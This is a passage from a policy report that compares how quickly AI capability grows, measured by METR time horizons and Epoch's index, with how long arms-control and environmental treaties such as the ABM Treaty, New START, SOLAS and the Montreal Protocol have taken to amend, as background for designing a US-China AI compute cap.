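A treaty between the United States and China alone would need only two ratifications, so the delay would depend on domestic approval. The United States belongs to only three of the six treaties in the table, and it took roughly five, six and ten years to accept their amendments. The NATO vote suggests that the Senate can act within weeks when senators of both parties see an emergency. It might approve a lower AI cap that quickly after a serious accident, but the two countries would want to lower the cap before an accident happened.

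### AI over the same months

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20 percent and GPT-4's stayed the same, the rise would still be about 49-fold.

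If governments had adopted an amendment on the day GPT-4 came out, it would have entered into force at the end of May 2025 on the Kigali Amendment's timetable, about ten weeks before GPT-5 came out. On the nuclear-material amendment's timetable, it would enter into force in January 2034.

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time),

with both times in months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of that differ. METR put it at about seven months over 2019 to 2025. More recent readings come to about four, among them the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops AI models itself. For Kigali's 26.5 months, a doubling time of seven months gives 3.8 doublings, or about 14-fold growth. A doubling time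 of four months gives 6.6 doublings, or about 100-fold. METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 was shorter still, at 89 days, which would give more than 500-fold.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest acceptable delay: the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor the parties can tolerate before a revision takes effect. For fourfold growth, or two doublings, the limit is 14 months at the slower rate and 8 months at the faster one. Kigali's first 20 ratifications took 13 months, which exceeds the faster rate's limit and, under the slower rate's limit, would leave only a few weeks for the negotiations, which took seven years.

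The formula is unreliable for long delays because no measurement supports extending the trend that far. Over the IMF's 61 months, it gives about 420-fold growth at a seven-month doubling time and 39,000-fold at four months. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, 39,000-fold growth would correspond to a task that takes one person about 70 working years. When an amendment takes five years or more, negotiators cannot predict which systems it will apply to.

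### Limits of the comparison

The measurements stop being reliable well before that. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, and a company could not leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. A 61-fold longer horizon therefore doesn't mean a system is 61 times as useful or as dangerous.

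Progress looks much steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the best score as 125.8 with GPT-4 and 150 with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, with no sign of acceleration in 2026. At that rate, it would rise by about 31 points during a delay of 26.5 months, more than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

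METR's time horizon and Epoch's index conflict less than they seem to, because their scales differ. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled about six times while the index rose 24 points, or roughly four points per doubling. A steady rise in the index can therefore describe the same progress as repeated doubling of the time horizon. Both measures support the claim that models change a great deal in the time even a fast amendment takes, but governments cannot use either one to determine how much the danger has grown.

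Both also describe development without a cap. Some of the progress came from larger training runs, which an effective cap would stop. Capability under the agreement should therefore grow more slowly than the formula predicts, though better data and algorithms would still raise it. This slowdown would give the parties to a working agreement more time to amend it, but they would have the least time if the first cap turned out to be too high.

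### Which terms age fast

Many clauses would still apply after large gains in AI capability. For example, the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must stay involved in military decisions applies equally whether a government's models can work alone for a minute or for a month.

A compute threshold is much more fragile, because it is only a proxy for capability. Lists go out of date when people switch to something unlisted, and the treaty itself can cause the switch. Manufacturers adopted HFCs as substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, and the parties then needed the Kigali Amendment to restrict HFCs as well. A cap on training compute could likewise lead developers to use more computation after training, when a model is answering questions, which the cap does not count.

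Test methods may become outdated fastest. METR published its current time-horizon method in January 2026, and by early May it had added a model at the upper limit of what the tasks can measure. If governments had written those tasks into a treaty in January, they would have needed harder ones within about four months, less time than any amendment in the table took.

An agreement's purposes go out of date slowly, and so do duties to report incidents and rights of inspection, if negotiators word them broadly. If developers moved from a few large data centres to many small ones, a right to inspect any site where someone trains a covered model would still work, but a right to inspect only the sites named in an annex would not. A clause that ages slowly may still have been wrong from the start. The nuclear-material convention originally left out domestic facilities, so technical change did not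 create the gap, but the parties still took almost eleven years to bring the correction into force.

How quickly a treaty term can be changed depends largely on where negotiators put it. Governments stopped using explicit acceptance for the technical parts of shipping treaties because it caused delays, and the London Protocol has a faster procedure for its annexes. Its parties changed an annex in November 2006 to allow carbon storage under the seabed for the first time, and the change took effect after 100 days. But the ban on exporting carbon dioxide for such storage was in the main text, in Article 6, and the amendment to lift it has been pending since 2009.

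## Arms and technology treaties overtaken by technical change

Rival governments have signed treaties limiting weapons that their engineers were still improving, and most of those treaties have ended. Technical change can make such a treaty ineffective in three ways: the quantity it limits may stop measuring what governments care about, engineers may build something its definitions don't cover, or the parties may negotiate an update that never takes legal effect.

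Arms treaties also end because a government no longer wants to be bound by them, and such a government has a motive to call the treaty outdated. A faster amendment procedure can fix outdated terms but does little to stop a government that wants to leave.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a race to build battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty set separate total tonnage limits for aircraft carriers.

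The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the next class below capital ships. A warship stayed outside the capital-ship totals if it did not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, and all five navies began building cruisers at or near that size. Battleship tonnage still measured battleship strength fairly well, but much of the competition had moved to ships the totals did not count.

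The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty left total cruiser tonnage unlimited. A conference in Geneva failed to close that gap in 1927, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, those two countries and Japan agreed on total tonnages for cruisers, with separate limits for ships carrying guns above and below 6.1 inches. France and Italy refused these limits, so the treaty let the other three exceed their totals if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened their security. The US Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9, three months after signature. Nearly all of the eight-year delay came from disagreement between governments rather than from ratification.

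Japan evaded the new line at 6.1 inches by building cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, in turrets that its shipyards could replace with 8-inch ones. It replaced them after the limits had lapsed.

A political dispute ended the naval treaty system, and a better definition of a cruiser would not have saved it. Japan's navy wanted equality with the American and British navies. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice.

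*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, treats this history as a warning. It says Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty and built without restriction, while the others had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. It leaves out that one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so all five navies were free of it at the end of 1936. The warning still has some basis, because Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to keep limits on the size of ships and guns. Britain gave its next five battleships 14-inch guns, while Japan began a battleship with 18.1-inch guns in 1937.

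### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

The R Street Institute also argues that formal limits on AI could not work, because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It holds that nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that correlates with capability, and that outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one in violation.

The objection to parameters is fair, but Finke assumes a cap on training compute, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Tonnage, like compute, was an imperfect proxy. Under nominally the same 35,000-ton limit, a battleship that the United States finished in 1941 had as many 16-inch guns as one that Britain finished in 1927 and was about five knots faster.

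The two proxies differ in how quickly they become outdated. A gain of five knots took fourteen years. If developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result, as in the earlier illustration, after three years a fixed cap would allow results that would have required 27 times as much compute at signing.

Tonnage also measured a stock of ships, which took years to build and remained in service for decades. Training compute measures an activity:

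training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. It performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days. An inspector would therefore need to know how the chips had been used that week as well as how many there were.

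Chips are therefore a closer match for warships than training compute is. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Tonnage was harder to verify than the R Street Institute implies. The Washington treaty provided no inspectors, and Japan and Italy both built nominally 10,000-ton cruisers that exceeded the limit by a thousand tons or more.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

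In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against each other's long-range missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The Senate approved the protocol in 1975, so the need for a two-thirds vote did not stop a change to the treaty's central limit when both governments wanted it.

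The negotiators also tried to plan for inventions. They banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, partly to ease what Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* calls "pressures of technological change". They added Agreed Statement D to cover defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If such systems were created, limits on them would be "subject to discussion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the discussions would take place in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of officials from both sides.

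In Agreed Statement D, the two sides promised a discussion but did not make clear what each could do before they reached an agreement. This mattered in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's administration was researching space-based defences. The treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, the three components were only examples, so the ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered lasers too. In 1985 the administration announced a broader reading, under which the bans applied only to the three components that existed in 1972. This reading allowed it to develop and test a laser in space and required it to discuss only the laser's deployment. This dispute led the Senate to adopt its 1988 condition on interpreting the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Bill Clinton's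 administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

After Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against such attacks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed these theatre defences but prohibited giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, and it set no numerical threshold to distinguish them from strategic defences.

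In March 1997, Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that neither side would test theatre defences against target missiles faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The two limits correspond, since a missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to travel between continents. Limiting the targets also helped with verification, because each side could observe the other's tests more easily than it could judge the quality of an interceptor.

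In September the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that fixed this line and recognised the four former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* describes. The agreements also ruled out space-based interceptors for theatre defence, according to the text on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website.

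None of this took effect. A 1994 statute already required treaty procedure for any agreement that substantively modified the ABM Treaty. On 14 May 1997, the Senate voted 100 to 0 for an unrelated agreement on the forces Russia could keep on Europe's northern and southern flanks. As a condition, the president had to certify that he would submit to the Senate any agreement that added parties to the ABM Treaty or changed its geographic scope. The flank agreement had to enter into force by the next day, and Clinton gave the certification immediately. He never submitted the September agreements, for which he had little prospect of finding 67 votes.

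The delay also damaged START II, a treaty that would have cut the U.S. and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on the condition that the United States first ratify the 1997 ABM agreements, and the treaty never entered into force.

Senate approval of the 1997 agreements would probably not have saved the ABM Treaty. The agreements concerned theatre defences, but in 1999 Congress voted for a policy of defending the entire country as soon as the technology allowed, which the treaty prohibited. The Clinton administration tried to negotiate a further change, but Russia refused. The Federation of American Scientists lists a document on a proposed protocol from January 2000. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June.

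A Senate vote for the 1997 agreements would have answered critics who claimed that the ABM Treaty had died with the Soviet Union. It would also have met Russia's condition for bringing START II into force, so an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would have put more at risk. That might have delayed Bush's withdrawal, but he would still have wanted a national missile defence that Russia would not accept.

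Some of the senators who demanded a vote on the treaty's new parties did so because they opposed the treaty and expected the vote to defeat it. The dispute over the Senate's control of amendments was therefore largely the same as the dispute over missile defence. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the same tactic if changes to it needed 67 Senate votes.

### Conventional forces in Europe

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 is a clearer case of a repair that never took effect. It set equal limits for two groups of states, NATO's members and the Soviet Union with its allies. Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The eastern alliance dissolved the next year, and several of its members later joined NATO. Limits for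 two opposing groups made little sense after countries had changed sides, even though the tanks were as easy to count as before.

In 1999 the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group limits with limits for each country and its territory. All 30 had to ratify it. Russia did, but NATO's members refused to until Russia kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Clinton would not submit the treaty to the Senate until Russia complied, and later presidents never submitted it, so the Senate never voted on it.

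Russia came to resent the original Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, but they were not parties to the treaty and it had no procedure for admitting them, so it set no limits on NATO forces there. The adapted treaty would have let them join. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, although the treaty had no clause allowing this, and formally withdrew in November 2023. NATO's members then suspended the treaty as well.

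New weapons had little to do with the loss of the CFE treaty. Small explosive drones have destroyed many tanks in Ukraine, and the treaty's five categories were not designed for them, but Russia had stopped complying long before those drones mattered. The case mainly shows the risk of linking a treaty's repair to other demands. Governments held up a repair that both sides had signed in order to gain something else, and then lost the treaty they were trying to use as leverage. If a new cap in an AI agreement needed every party's ratification, a party could likewise withhold its own, for example over a trade dispute.

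### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both governments knew this was inaccurate but accepted it because it simplified counting.

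New START's definitions covered some new Russian weapons but not others. Avangard is a glider that separates from a long-range ballistic missile after launch and flies most of the way by itself. The treaty already covered such missiles, and Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019. A nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia was also developing, did not fit any existing category. Either party could raise the question of a "new kind" of strategic arm in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, but the commission could limit a weapon only if both governments agreed. This clause had the same weakness as Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty, and neither the torpedo nor the cruise missile came under the limits.

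New START had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years (The Moscow Times, 2026). Joe Biden used the extension two weeks after he took office in 2021. He did not need a new Senate vote, because it had approved the option with the rest of the treaty in 2010. A second extension would have required an amendment.

Politics stopped New START from working properly before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped the required exchanges of data, though both sides said they still observed the limits. The US compliance report for 2024 said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

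In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. That left a political commitment by one side, without inspections. In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

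Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that a new treaty should cover Russia's novel systems and shorter-range nuclear weapons, and address China's growing arsenal. Only the demand to cover novel systems concerns technical change. The United States had accepted a treaty without the shorter-range weapons in 2010. China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times, but most of the added weapons were of familiar kinds.

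A treaty between two countries can thus become outdated when a third catches up, even if the treaty's definitions and numerical limits still work. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face this risk from any other state that bought enough chips. New START might still have expired even if a second extension had been legal. DiNanno said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been lawful, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

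### Treaties that outlive their use

A treaty remains law on paper even after technology has made it useless. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in *Jurisprudential space junk*, compares such treaties to dead satellites that stay in orbit. Governments may neither apply them nor bother to replace them.

The London naval treaty of 1930 required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship. Unlike the treaty's tonnage limits, this rule had no end date. But submarines were easy to attack on the surface, especially once merchant ships carried guns and radios, and they had no room for another ship's crew. In the Second World War both sides sank merchant ships without warning, although the rule was still in force.

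Crootof's comparison of outdated treaties to space junk fits the large arms treaties less well. New START expired, and the Washington and ABM treaties ended after one party gave notice, so none of them remains in force. The CFE Treaty comes closest because it still formally exists, though most of its parties have suspended it, but they did so because of political conflict. An AI cap could more easily stay in force after it stopped working than any of these treaties. If new training methods let developers build what they liked without exceeding the cap, no government would need to withdraw, and leaders could keep citing the agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

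### Definitions by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has withstood technical change much better. It bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin, of types or in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. Arms-control lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, because it depends on a substance's intended use and not on whether the substance appears on a list. Scientists learned to edit genes and build viruses from synthetic DNA decades after the negotiations, and the ban covered weapons made in these ways without amendment.

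The disadvantage is that an inspector has to judge purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the equipment looks much the same if it is making a weapon. The Convention has no inspectorate, and talks on adding verification measures collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons programme soon after signing, and the R Street Institute cites this as evidence against formal limits on AI.

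The Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker evidence against general definitions, because it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, which would have been on any list the negotiators wrote. A list would have helped inspectors know what to look for, but there were no inspections.

An experiment in *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) supports the idea that broad wording works better for new inventions. Canfil recruited 450 law students and lawyers through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They advised on an imaginary treaty that limited each country to 1,000 satellites of a restricted type, and decided whether a new satellite counted. Canfil varied whether the treaty used specific or more general terms, and whether the satellite was an ordinary improvement or used a kind of orbit the drafters had not considered.

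When the treaty's terms were specific, participants readily applied it to the ordinary satellite but tended to exempt the novel one. The estimated effect of novelty was almost five points on a seven-point scale. When the terms were more general, participants tended to restrict both satellites. Some participants advised a neutral registration office, and others advised the government that had invented the satellite and was eager to launch it. The two groups' conclusions did not differ significantly, though those advising the government relied more on its reputation and less on the wording of the treaty.

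The participants had no real satellite to lose, and lawyers for a government or an AI company would face more pressure to find an exemption. Canfil therefore adds historical cases. One is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poisonous and "other gases" in war in fewer than 350 words. When American and South Vietnamese forces used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, most governments took the Protocol to cover them, and the United States eventually gave up most such use. Canfil counts this as a success for general wording. But in 1975 the American government still maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas and described its restraint as national policy, so the wording seems to have changed what the United States did without changing its reading of the law. Canfil contrasts the Protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its parties had to revise the treaty's lists of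 chemicals after Russia used an unlisted nerve agent, although the treaty also has a general-purpose definition of chemical weapons.

Canfil also distinguishes general terms from vague ones. A general term covers a broad category, as "vehicle" covers cars and carts, while a vague term has uncertain edges, which lets each government interpret it in its own favour. In an AI agreement, "computation used to train or run a model" would be general, and would still cover developers who moved their computation from training to answering questions. "Unacceptably dangerous system" would be vague, and two governments with different aims would probably disagree about its meaning as soon as a valuable system was at stake. Even with a general definition, inspectors would face the same problem they have in biology, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

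## Amendment without fresh ratification: tacit acceptance, opt-outs and majority decisions

General wording can extend a treaty to a new invention, but the parties have to amend the text to lower a numerical limit. Some treaties avoid the long wait for ratifications by counting a government's silence as acceptance. Others let a majority of the parties adopt amendments that bind either everyone or only those that do not object.

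### Four families of procedure

The count of 691 environmental agreements mentioned earlier comes from Bélanger and Morin's *Treaty amendment procedures*. The 335 agreements that have any amendment procedure contain 491 in total, because an agreement can have one for its main text and another for its annexes. Bélanger and Morin group the procedures into four families, according to how the parties adopt an amendment, how it enters into force and which parties it then binds.

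Suppose ten states have agreed on an AI cap and nine want to lower it. Under a hard veto, the tenth can keep the old cap in force for everyone. This keeps the rules the same for every state, but it makes amending the treaty about as hard as negotiating a new one.

A soft veto also lets the tenth state block the lower cap. If it doesn't block the cap, it can still decline to ratify it, and the lower cap then binds only the states that accept it. A government can therefore avoid blame by letting through an amendment it never intends to accept.

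Under a soft majority procedure, the nine can adopt the lower cap over the tenth state's objection, but the tenth can stay out. No state can block the others, but states may end up bound by different versions of the treaty. Under a hard majority procedure, the nine decide for all ten, and the tenth can avoid the lower cap only by leaving the agreement.

| Family | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
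|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | 34% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

Parties amended treaties that had soft majority procedures about three times as often as treaties that had hard vetoes. The procedure may account for only part of the difference, because about 45 percent of soft majority procedures apply only to annexes, where changes tend to be smaller, compared with 25 percent in the other families. The survey is mainly descriptive and does not separate these effects.

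Splitting, where parties to the same treaty end up with different obligations, is a real drawback. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts certain long-lasting toxic chemicals, and its parties had added 20 substances to the original 12 by the time of the survey. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

Only 16 of the 491 procedures are hard majorities, which can impose an amendment on a state that neither accepts it nor leaves the treaty. Most of those 16 cover minor matters. The few that could impose serious obligations belong to treaties that the parties have never amended.

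The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, one of this small group, is a useful precedent for AI. It prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A majority of its parties can adopt an amendment that binds all of them, but only if the United States, Britain and Russia are in the majority. In 1991 other members called a conference to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States made clear that it would veto the change, and the treaty stayed as it was.

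Bélanger and Morin found that hard vetoes are more common in treaties that include the United States or Russia. China belongs to more treaties with soft majorities, though partly because it joins mostly large agreements. American negotiators would probably start by asking for a veto. In a treaty with China alone, the United States would have one anyway, so the choice between the families starts to matter when other states join.

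### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for ships' construction and safety equipment. Under its 1960 version, an amendment could enter into force only after two-thirds of the parties accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. As membership grew, an amendment usually came to need more acceptances than the treaty itself had needed to enter into force.

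In 1974 governments adopted a new convention, which contained the stalled amendments and a faster procedure for later ones. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces this procedure from Article VIII of the convention. A government proposes a change, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to SOLAS may take part, including any that do not belong to the IMO. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must support the change, and at least a third of all parties must be present.

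The IMO then sends the adopted text to every party. A change to the technical annex counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting choose it. The change fails if, during that time, more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume. Otherwise, it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

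Suppose SOLAS has 150 parties. Under the 1960 rule, an amendment needed 100 acceptances, so a government that didn't respond in effect counted against it. Under the new rule, silence counts as acceptance. If only 50 parties attend the meeting, 34 of them can adopt the amendment, and stopping it then takes 51 objections, or fewer if the objectors have half the tonnage.

The IMO says that amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months under this procedure. In May 2014, for example, the committee adopted changes to its code on life-saving appliances. The changes counted as accepted on 1 July 2015 and took effect on 1 January 2016, about 19 months after adoption. Bélanger and Morin report that the parties have amended the 1974 convention 58 times.

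A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but objecting can hurt its shipowners. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet the convention's standards, and other parties need not recognise an objector's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and other parties must still recognise its ships' certificates. Changes to the convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex still follow the old rule, which requires two-thirds of the parties to accept them explicitly.

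### Chemicals, ozone and disease

The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats silence as acceptance, but it does not allow opt-outs. Its annex lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. When the treaty's Executive Council recommends a change to the list, the change counts as approved if no party objects within 90 days. It binds all parties 180 days after they receive notice of the approval. If any party objects, the decision goes to a conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

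On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not on the list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of these agents that October. The Executive Council backed their proposal in January 2019, but after an objection it went to the conference, which adopted it and a separate Russian proposal by consensus that November. Both changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, even though the parties had a strong motive and no ratifications to wait for. Most of that time passed before adoption, and tacit acceptance can do little to shorten that stage.

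Under a procedure called adjustment, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the quantities and deadlines for substances the treaty already controls. They try for consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out notice of it. The procedure does not rely on tacit acceptance, and parties cannot opt out.

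In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. It took effect the following May. The Kigali Amendment took more than three times as long to take effect because adding new substances requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. An AI agreement could make the same distinction. Cutting the cap on training compute would be an adjustment, while a first cap on the computation models use to answer questions would need an amendment. Whether an adjustment has legal force inside each country is a separate problem.

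States probably accept being outvoted on these adjustments because they have already agreed to phase out the substance, and a vote can change only how quickly they do so. The separate majorities also prevent developing and richer countries from outvoting each other. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though they negotiate knowing that a vote is possible.

Any state can reject an amendment to the International Health Regulations, which set out how governments must detect and report outbreaks, but objecting states cannot block it for the others, even as a group. On 1 June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted amendments that included a new alert level called a pandemic emergency. States had ten months from formal notice to reject them. The United States did so on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, and the amendments entered into force for most other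 parties on 19 September.

Joe Biden's administration had joined the consensus on these amendments, but Donald Trump's rejected them six months after taking office, without needing a vote in Congress. If an objection period runs across an election, the next government can refuse what the last one negotiated. An exit veto like the one for NATO would not necessarily prevent this, because a country that opts out of an amendment stays in the treaty. Congress would have to write a separate rule for opt-outs.

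### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO has used tacit acceptance for about fifty years, mostly for changes that few people outside shipping noticed. The Net-Zero Framework is the most politically demanding change that governments have tried to make this way. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by about 2050. The framework would enforce that target through amendments to Annex VI of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships.

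Under the framework, ships would have to use progressively cleaner fuel, and owners of ships that exceeded the limits could compensate by paying into a new fund. The fund would reward ships with very low emissions and help developing countries adapt. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce more than 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to the IMO.

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Many governments abstained, and the United States did not attend. BIMCO, an international association of shipping companies, called this level of support "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

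Approval settled only which text the committee would vote on later. Adoption required the agreement of two-thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting. Annex VI had 108 parties, with more than 97 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. After adoption, governments would have ten months to object. Objections from at least a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the tonnage, would stop the framework. Otherwise, it would enter into force six months later, sixteen months after adoption. The drafters had counted on this timetable when they set 1 January 2028 as the start of the first monitoring year.

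Over the summer the United States campaigned against the framework. It threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against governments that supported a global fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

When the committee met in October 2025 to adopt the text, opponents proposed using MARPOL's explicit acceptance procedure. Many governments supported this, while others insisted on the usual tacit acceptance. BIMCO points out that explicit acceptance would have made the framework's start date uncertain and probably much later, if it took effect at all. The start dates set for some obligations might have passed before the rules that created them were in force.

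The committee never voted on the proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. If the 49 governments that opposed adjournment had voted for the framework and the other 57 against it, it would have received 46 percent, far short of two-thirds. This is only a rough guide, because not every IMO member could have voted on adoption and some supporters of the adjournment might have abstained. Even so, the framework would probably have failed.

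The adjournment also held up three uncontroversial amendments that the IMO had bundled with the framework. One tightens limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. The committee adopted it separately at its next session, which ended on 1 May 2026, and it enters into force on 1 September 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The ordinary procedure still worked for uncontroversial changes, but with a delay of about six months.

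Before that session, the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. The draft remained under consideration, unchanged, and nearly 100 delegations spoke about how to proceed, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The committee planned to resume the adjourned meeting on 4 December 2026.

Another week of talks in November, for which nearly 1,400 people registered, did not resolve the dispute (PortNews, 2026). Most of the states that spoke still supported the framework's design, according to a University College London account cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But several delegations argued that mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's legal division had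 earlier advised that MARPOL could be used for the fund if the parties chose to do so.

The committee then extended its regular session into the day reserved for the vote, so the adjourned meeting did not resume. By the end, governments had agreed only on an outline for a new text. The outline weakens the framework by replacing the two levels of emission limits with a single level that would split later, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Companies might also be able to invest in emission-cutting projects and earn a return instead of paying into the fund.

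Negotiations resume in April 2027, and the rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez explained the decision not to force a vote by saying that governments still have to write guidelines and set up verification and certification, and that a divisive decision could make that work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

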